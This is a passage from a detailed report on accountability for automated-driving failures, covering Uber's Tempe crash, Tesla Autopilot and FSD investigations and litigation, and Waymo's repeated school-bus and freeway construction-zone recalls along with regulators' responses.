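Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the crash found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

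After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted managers who had tolerated a single controller working at night. Uber's managers had deliberately reduced the crew of each car to one, but no court decided whether that was a crime. Vasquez doesn't perfectly fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the death by doing her job. Still, Uber's engineers and managers had also contributed to the crash, and she was the only person convicted for it.

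Uber corrected many of the faults within nine months. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, and had the software keep a record of where an object had been. It also put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. But Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, and sold the division two years later, so there was little opportunity to learn whether the fixes worked.

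### Two Teslas and two crossing trucks

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. On 7 May 2016, a truck turned across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The car went under the side of the trailer, and its 40-year-old driver died. NHTSA (2018) investigated the crash on site. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 went under another crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died.

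| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Time with Autopilot on | 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip | About 10 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in total | Not detected in the last 8 seconds |
| Attempt to avoid the truck | None, by car or driver | None, by car or driver |

The driver at Williston could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds, according to *Driver in fatal Tesla Autopilot crash had seven seconds to take action*. An NHTSA spokesman said this was enough time to take "some action", but he didn't know whether it was enough to avoid the crash. A rough calculation suggests it was. At 74 mph the car covers about 230 metres in seven seconds, and a driver with the average takeover time from the experiments, 2.72 seconds, would need about 160 metres to react and stop.

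In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers from using the automation in conditions it wasn't designed for, and to find a better way to tell whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla designed Autopilot for highways without crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. It checked attention by sensing slight turning forces on the steering wheel, which show that someone is holding the wheel but not that they are looking at the road.

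The other five companies told the NTSB what they were doing about the recommendations, but Tesla had not formally replied by the time the board finished its Delray Beach investigation in 2020. Tesla had already shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, and it locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive if they ignored several warnings. But it still relied on the steering wheel to check attention, and Autopilot still worked on roads with crossing traffic. Tesla argued that limits on where a system works don't apply to Level 2, because the driver decides where it's safe to use. NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

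The cars in the two crashes used different camera systems. The Williston car's system came from a supplier, and by 2019 Tesla had replaced it with its own, which also didn't stop for a crossing truck. In both crashes, Tesla was relying on the driver to notice hazards the car missed.

The stricter warnings couldn't have helped much at Delray Beach, because the driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash. A steering-wheel check that lets drivers take their hands off even for a short time will miss a lapse that brief. If Autopilot had been blocked on that road, the driver might have paid attention, or he might have been just as distracted and hit the truck anyway.

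In its findings on the second crash, the NTSB criticised Tesla for allowing Autopilot on such roads, and NHTSA for having no way to check carmakers' safeguards. In later comments to NHTSA, the NTSB again stressed the need for attentive drivers and suitable roads, and attached a list of recommendations that were still open.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit stopped emergency vehicles. When it expanded the inquiry in June 2022, NHTSA reported that the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds in the crashes with video. It had detailed data for 11 collisions. The drivers in those collisions had mostly complied with Tesla's attention check, and all the cars had registered hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

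The investigation covered 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them because the data were too poor, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated. It sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- **Hitting something ahead (211 crashes).** An attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.
- **Leaving a slippery road (145).** Autopilot was on in wet or otherwise slippery conditions.
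- **Leaving the road after an accidental override (111).** The driver had turned the wheel enough to switch off the steering without meaning to.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out when a watchful driver would have seen the hazard. NHTSA found that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. The other 50 drivers had less than five seconds, so some of them may have had little chance to respond even if they had been watching.

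NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did so much of the driving that people trusted it, while its checks were too weak to keep them attentive. It called the resulting misuse "foreseeable". Tesla disagreed with the findings, Electrek (2024) reports, but in December 2023 it agreed to recall just over two million cars. The remedy was a software update with five parts:

- Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this setting, an accidental override turned off the cruise control as well as the steering, so the car slowed down and the driver was more likely to notice.
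- The car checked attention more strictly near traffic lights and stop signs.
- It also checked more closely just after the driver switched on Autopilot.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warnings were larger and higher on the screen.

Tesla's changes still let drivers use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, which the NTSB had recommended preventing six years earlier. In aircraft terms, Tesla had strengthened a soft limit, but the NTSB wanted a hard one.

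On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), nine of the cars hit something ahead, six lost control on a slippery surface, and five crashed after an accidental override, so all three kinds of crash happened again after the remedy.

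The update may have prevented other crashes, so these twenty don't show that it was useless. NHTSA was also concerned about the update's design. Existing owners had to find the single-pull setting in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. After releasing the new attention checks, Tesla had also changed how sensitive they were. When NHTSA's engineers covered the cabin camera, they found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. That test doesn't show how the update works when the camera has a clear view of the driver, but it is relevant because a driver could easily cover the camera.

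Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce hydroplaning and crashes in turn-only lanes, and NHTSA asked why the recall did not include them. A recall requires a company to publicly describe the defect and the remedy, but a company can fix a danger through an ordinary update without ever acknowledging it.

By January 2026, Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that need a workshop visit reach that share. But the figure doesn't measure how many crashes the update prevented. NHTSA aims to finish a recall query in eight months, but *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' software under investigation for traffic safety violations* reported in October 2025 that the query into this recall was still open after almost 18. NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed it since.

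### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets and handles turns and traffic lights. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA has two main investigations into how it drives.

Some of these crashes happened in sun glare, fog or dust. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviews nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software gave no warning or gave it only just before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in those FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to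 fail obviously, but in these crashes the driver may have had no sign that the system was failing.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the detection software. The repeat formula counts those seven months as part of the time to fix the flaw, although work on the fix had not begun. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to an undercount of crashes. A separate inquiry is looking into why Tesla apparently reported crashes late. ABC7 News' *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes* says that inquiry began in August 2025.

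NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This stage typically comes before a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for information in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to step in. In it, NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

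The other investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the agency was looking at 62 complaints by December. It is examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. Many of the drivers involved said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to take over.

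A driver may know from a general warning in the manual that she must watch the road, but not that the car is about to run a red light. Whether she can be expected to stop it depends on how soon she could have noticed the error, and finding that out requires the car's data.

The public can see little of that data. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation, nearly all of them blacked out or requests from Tesla to keep material confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) relied on similarly redacted federal records. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in public accountability. Tesla and NHTSA may know what happened, but nobody outside can check whether they have dealt with it properly.

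### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection with a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the far shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

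McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on a road it wasn't designed for and didn't make sure the driver was watching. They called Tesla's warnings inadequate and said its marketing had led drivers to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

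In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million. Tesla owes a third of that, plus the $200 million the jury awarded in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

| | Harm found by the jury | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
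| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | $129 million | About $243 million |

This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California state courts in 2023 and had settled many other claims, so one large award is weak evidence of what a typical victim receives.

The jury blamed the driver, McGee, twice as much as the company. He had chosen to take his eyes off the road, so he was blamed for something within his control. The verdict fits the experiments in which people mostly blamed a distracted driver, but it also shows that jurors who hear weeks of evidence about a design may give the manufacturer a substantial share of the blame.

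Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee alone was to blame, that the car wasn't defective, and that the company hadn't shown the reckless disregard for life that Florida law requires for punitive damages. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash, as Curley (2026) reported on 9 November. The plaintiffs respond that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

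A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*. Kang also reports that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court that such awards could stifle innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers countered that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, according to Curley. All of these groups have an interest in the outcome, and the economic research on innovation does not clearly support either side.

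NHTSA found that drivers' misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable, which weakens the objection about reckless drivers. Tesla's point about the accelerator is more serious because it concerns cause. If McGee would have driven through the intersection at 62 mph in any car, a better attention check might have changed nothing. The plaintiffs answer that he reached for the phone because he trusted Autopilot, and that Autopilot shouldn't have been available there. The jury accepted enough of this to find Tesla partly responsible, but no one can test whether McGee would have crashed without Autopilot.

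The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the limit were based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, it would be about $128 million, and the total would fall to about $170 million. If it were based on the whole $129 million, it would be $387 million, which wouldn't reduce the award.

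The appeal could greatly change Tesla's incentive to fix defects, which in the economic models depends on how much of the harm it pays for. In this case, Tesla would pay for a third of the harm without punitive damages, about 1.3 times the harm with the limit on punitive damages, and about 1.9 times under the full verdict. Making Tesla pay more than the harm in one case may make sense if it pays little or nothing in many others, but nobody outside the company knows what it has paid in settlements.

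### Checking attention or limiting the road

Companies can try to prevent these crashes by making drivers pay attention, restricting where the automation works, or adding a backup that doesn't need the driver, but each approach misses some cases.

| Design | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel sensor | Hands off the wheel | A driver who holds the wheel and looks away |
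| Cabin camera with alerts | Eyes off the road | Daydreaming, and very short glances away |
| Suspension after repeated warnings | Habitual inattention | A careful driver's first lapse |
| Restriction to suitable roads | Use among crossing traffic | Stopped vehicles on a suitable road |
| Automatic emergency braking | Some hazards, whether or not the driver is watching | Objects it doesn't detect, or speeds too high for it |

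There is good evidence against relying on a steering-wheel sensor to check that drivers are paying attention. In the 11 emergency-vehicle crashes with detailed data, every driver passed the sensor's check and none reacted in time. A camera measures something closer to attention, but it helps only if it leads to a prompt warning. Uber's camera recorded Vasquez repeatedly looking down, but nobody was watching the video live.

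Other carmakers adopted driver-monitoring cameras and road restrictions earlier than Tesla. General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 with a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes, and allowed it only on highways the company had mapped. Ford's BlueCruise works in much the same way. A restriction to highways without crossing traffic would have kept Autopilot from operating on the roads at Williston, Delray Beach and Key Largo.

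But limiting a system to certain roads and monitoring the driver with a camera doesn't rule out a repeat. In early 2024, two Ford cars with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia at night, killing three people. Ford allowed the system on both types of road, and both cars had cameras pointed at the driver. That March, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor, including BlueCruise, so a company can install a camera without using it well.

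The best evidence for a backup is Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash with and without automatic braking, though Volvo also made the braking system. In NHTSA's Tesla investigation, automatic braking intervened in about half of the emergency-vehicle crashes but didn't prevent them. The investigation looked at crashes, not at cars that stopped in time, so it doesn't show how often automatic braking fails.

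The same goes for attention checks, so these cases, like the aviation ones, can't show how many crashes a safeguard prevents. To work that out, researchers need to know how far cars drive with and without the safeguard.

In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the recall remedy, and for the number of warnings drivers received. A comparison would need care because owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers, nearly every car now has the remedy, and Tesla was releasing other updates at the same time. But the comparison would provide much better evidence than the 20 crashes. NHTSA has not yet published a result.

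## Driverless cars that repeated a failure after a fix

A company that runs driverless cars can't blame an inattentive driver when its software makes a mistake. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out across two lanes. A driverless car run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Both cars ran the same software, which wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo updated the software across its fleet within about a month. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists this error among several that led Waymo to issue recalls.

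Two months earlier, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. When Cruise staff met officials the next day, they didn't mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one.

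Usually only the operator has a full recording of what a driverless car did, so regulators depend heavily on the operator's honesty. The evidence on Waymo's later failures is better, because school buses often carry cameras and Waymo described the defects in its recall reports.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a small sign on the side, is extended. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped correctly and then drove on too soon. Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

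Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. The company reported that this feature had caused no such behaviour until a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, the error could develop in four steps:

1. The car stops, or begins to stop, for a school bus.
2. The software predicts what the bus and the other vehicles nearby intend to do.
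3. From that prediction, it wrongly concludes that the car is in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drives on to clear the way, although the bus's lights are still flashing.

The new prediction method and the older feature may each have looked harmless when engineers tested them separately. Perrow's theory that accidents come from unexpected combinations fits this case well.

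The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it with the stop arm still out. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later recognised it as the first known case. In October its engineers investigated why cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update, and by 17 November all 3,067 cars had it. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

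The fix took eight weeks from the first known case. Waymo owns the cars, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of owners to install it. Every car already had the fix when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, so the recall mainly put the defect on the public record.

NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a single incident. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, passed in front of a bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. This may not have been the same error as the one in Waymo's report, which is about cars that stop for a bus and then set off again.

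In Austin, Texas, the school district had documented 19 incidents by late November and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, adds that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

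Any of these measures would have cut the number of encounters in the repeat formula while Waymo checked whether its fix worked. The fix had not solved the problem, although Waymo could reasonably believe it had, since every car had had the update for a week when Topka wrote. Stopping for a few hours a day would have protected children despite that mistake.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. It was a clear day. The bus's red lights were flashing, and both of its stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, mainly from video:

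1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

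Nobody was hurt. Austin reported another Waymo car passing a bus two days later, this time on a route for children with special needs.

The November update was supposed to stop cars from driving on to get out of a bus's way. This car moved because a person had wrongly told it that the signals weren't active, and nothing in the NTSB's preliminary account suggests that it moved to get out of the bus's way. The update may therefore have worked as Waymo intended and still left the children at that stop in the same danger.

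A company can remove one cause of a failure without preventing the failure from happening again. Engineers who test a fix check whether the old error is gone, but parents want to know whether the cars still pass school buses. A car might do so because its software misses the lights, predicts the bus's movements badly, loses sight of the bus behind a truck, or gets bad advice. The Therac-25's manufacturer made the same kind of mistake when it fixed a switch but left the software errors in place.

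Waymo could program its cars to stay stopped while they detect a stop arm, whatever the remote agent answers. That would help only if the software recognised the stop arm, and the car's question to the agent suggests that the software hadn't identified it with confidence. Waymo could also require two agents to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each agent were wrong once in 100 answers, independently of the other, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. In practice, both might be wrong more often, because the same poor picture could mislead them.

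Stopped cars can cause harm too. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled during a San Francisco blackout and blocked emergency vehicles, and a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to move one. Waymo therefore had a good reason to design cars that don't get in the way. But a car that waits too long for a school bus usually delays other people by only a minute or two, while one that leaves too early might kill a child, so the car should need much stronger evidence to move than to stay where it is.

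### Who answers for a remote worker's mistake

Under SAE's definitions, the agent in Michigan was only giving advice, not driving. That is a strange description of what happened in Austin, where the car had stopped and then moved off because of the agent's answer. The agent had no steering wheel or brake pedal but in effect decided whether the car passed the bus.

If the car had hit a child, the civil claim would probably have been fairly simple. The family could have sued Waymo whether the software or the agent was at fault, because American employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. The claim could be harder if the agent worked for a contractor, because companies are often not liable for a contractor's mistakes. NHTSA avoided this difficulty in its information request by defining "Waymo" to include contractors under its control, and the driving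 system to include anything off the vehicle that contributes to its operation. But those definitions only cover what Waymo has to tell NHTSA and don't determine who must pay damages.

Whether the agent deserves blame depends on facts that neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published. Some blame is fair if a clear picture showed flashing lights and the agent wasn't paying attention. It is much less fair if the picture was dark or delayed, or if the agent had only a few seconds to answer. The question may also have been confusing, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off.

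The agent could easily become a moral crumple zone, since "human error" is a convenient explanation for a company that sells automation. So far this hasn't happened. The NTSB didn't name the agent, and public criticism has focused on Waymo. The company chose the question the agent was asked, the agent's training and the rule that one answer was enough, so it should be held responsible for most of what followed, even if the agent was careless.

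Outsiders also can't easily judge how reliable remote assistance is. School Bus Fleet reports that Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, how often their remote workers step in, and all of them refused to say. Markey also found that only Waymo used agents overseas, and that a substantial share of Waymo's agents had no US driver's licence. Overseas staffing didn't cause the Austin failure, because that answer came from Michigan, but an agent who has never had to learn American school bus rules may need more training.

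We can learn very little from one wrong answer unless we know how many questions the agents answered. If agents answer 1,000 questions about school buses every week and get 99% of them right, ten cars a week will receive bad advice. If they answer ten a week at the same rate, a car will receive bad advice about five times a year. These mistakes are also harder to remove than a software error. Waymo can update 3,067 cars in 12 days, but it has to train each agent separately, and even trained agents make mistakes.

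### Whether the school bus fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into the school bus remedy. The agency had found that most of the incidents reported in its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars. It also wants to know what caused the later ones. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If NHTSA meets its usual eight-month target, it will finish in July 2027.

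Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the cars may have kept passing buses through the winter until a further change stopped this or made it much rarer. In that case, the recall remedy was incomplete, but Waymo solved most of the problem four or five months later.

Both statements are weaker than they sound, because NHTSA gave no count and the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. For example, if Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in the eight school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, most incidents would have happened after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by two thirds.

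Waymo's figure counts only citations, and a car can pass a bus without getting one if no camera or police officer catches it. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, whereas in Atlanta someone had to notice the car. The absence of new citations is therefore fairly good news about Austin, but not about cities where few buses have cameras.

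Even on the most favourable reading, the January incident shows that the danger remained after the fix. Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone outside a company can tell whether its next one has worked. NHTSA's recall query is one way to check, but it began almost a year after Waymo finished the update. An agency could instead require a company to report every school bus its cars pass in the first three months after a fix, which would reveal a failure much sooner.

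### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. By April 2026, its cars were driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the spring incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, draw on a later filing for their accounts of the autumn.

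| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | How Waymo responded |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, in six incidents | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| June | – | Updated the software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
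| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Tightened the limits on where the cars could drive on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered closed lanes in three more incidents | Added restrictions to all 4,488 cars by 11 November |

The failure had already come back once before the June recall. Waymo's first response in April was mostly operational. It tried to track planned closures better and route cars around them. This could help with the Phoenix incidents, in which cars missed signs for closures scheduled in advance, but seven cars still entered the Bay Area lanes a month later.

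Waymo said those cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second explanation, which resembles the school bus defect, the software followed one sensible rule when it should have followed another. It put avoiding hazards ahead of staying out of closed lanes, much as it had put keeping out of a bus's way ahead of staying put while children crossed. Fixing the order of two rules doesn't ensure that the software will order the next pair correctly.

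The seven incursions on one day also show how cars that share software can repeat the same failure. After the first incursion, Waymo had information that could have protected the other six cars, if it had noticed in time. It had faced this problem on a smaller scale in Phoenix in 2023, when a second car hit the towed pickup a few minutes after the first.

In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when it drove into a construction zone and police chased it. Slade told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that the car sped up and that he thought they were going to die. As a passenger he could do little, whereas in a car with driver assistance he could have braked. The Waymo eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

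The June remedy included new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them the right priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote workers more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. All 3,871 recalled cars had the software by 29 June, four days after the company began returning to freeways.

The autumn incidents that Waymo listed began in October or later, at least 14 weeks after that return. The remedy may have prevented some incursions in the meantime, but the cars may also have met fewer closures over the summer, or earlier incidents may have gone unnoticed. Waymo began offering freeway rides in Austin in September, which gave its cars more chances to fail.

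In November, Waymo filed a new recall for what it calls a failure involving closed freeway lanes. In some of the eight earlier incidents, patrol cars or work vehicles may have closed the lane instead of cones, so the cause may differ from the one Waymo addressed in June, though the danger to a road worker in the lane is the same. The three incidents on 9 November are harder to treat as a new failure, because the cars drove into construction areas marked with cones, as they had in May.

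### California's order of 11 November

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permit, barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. The department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. It cited three cars that had driven into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to get past highway patrol officers on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow traffic to clear the road ahead. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

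The DMV stressed that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The DMV will lift the order only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it is returning to human supervision while it works on the software.

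Keeping the cars off freeways is cruder than a software update but more reliable. The cars then meet no freeway closures, so the restriction works whatever the cause of the failure turns out to be. Grounding the 737 MAX worked the same way. The NTSB also wanted this kind of restriction for Autopilot, but Tesla rejected it. Waymo loses some business while the restriction lasts, which gives it a reason to find a fix that will satisfy the DMV.

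The DMV's order also shifts the burden of proof to the company. NHTSA's recall query into school buses lets the cars keep driving while the agency investigates whether the remedy failed, whereas the DMV's order keeps them off freeways until the company provides evidence that the remedy works. The DMV's approach is safer when a failure has recurred after two attempts to stop it, though it could keep a good system off the road for months if the department is slow or asks for too much.

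On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one of them for the closed lanes. Each covered 4,488 cars. At the end of the month, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a permanent remedy and was using the freeway ban as a stopgap.

The other recall followed a collision in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car obeyed the officer's signal and stopped. Vehicles crossing the intersection then blocked its view of the officer, and when they had passed, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had dropped the order to stop once it lost sight of the officer. Waymo completed that update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

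This error resembles that of Uber's test car in Tempe, whose software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Each company wrote its own software and the details differ, but both cars had useful information and lost it a few seconds later. An engineer at a third company could learn from this shared failure without seeing either program.

### Failures per bus and per mile

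The number of incidents can grow without the cars getting worse. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Incidents involving school buses or closed lanes could also be rising in number while their rate per mile falls.

For these failures, counting failures per stopped school bus or closed lane that the cars meet is more useful than counting them per mile, because a car can drive thousands of miles at night without meeting a school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but no answer is public.

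The comparison with human drivers is just as uncertain. In Austin, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passings a year nationwide, or about one for every six of the roughly 240 million licensed drivers in the United States. Austin and Atlanta documented 25 Waymo incidents in the autumn of 2025, or one for every 123 cars in the recall.

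This comparison unfairly makes Waymo look far better than people, because the national figure is an estimate of all passings, whereas the Waymo figure includes only those that a camera or a witness caught. The Waymo figure also covers only one autumn, and most of Waymo's cars were in other cities. Koopman's rough calculation instead puts Waymo's rate at perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human passing rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give them.

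Koopman also argues that a human driver who passed dozens of school buses would probably have lost their licence. Waymo's incidents came from a fleet of 3,067 cars that together drive far more than any person does, so it would be unfair to judge the cars' average driving as if one driver had caused them all. But it's reasonable to expect more of Waymo than of 3,067 separate drivers, because it can correct every car at once.

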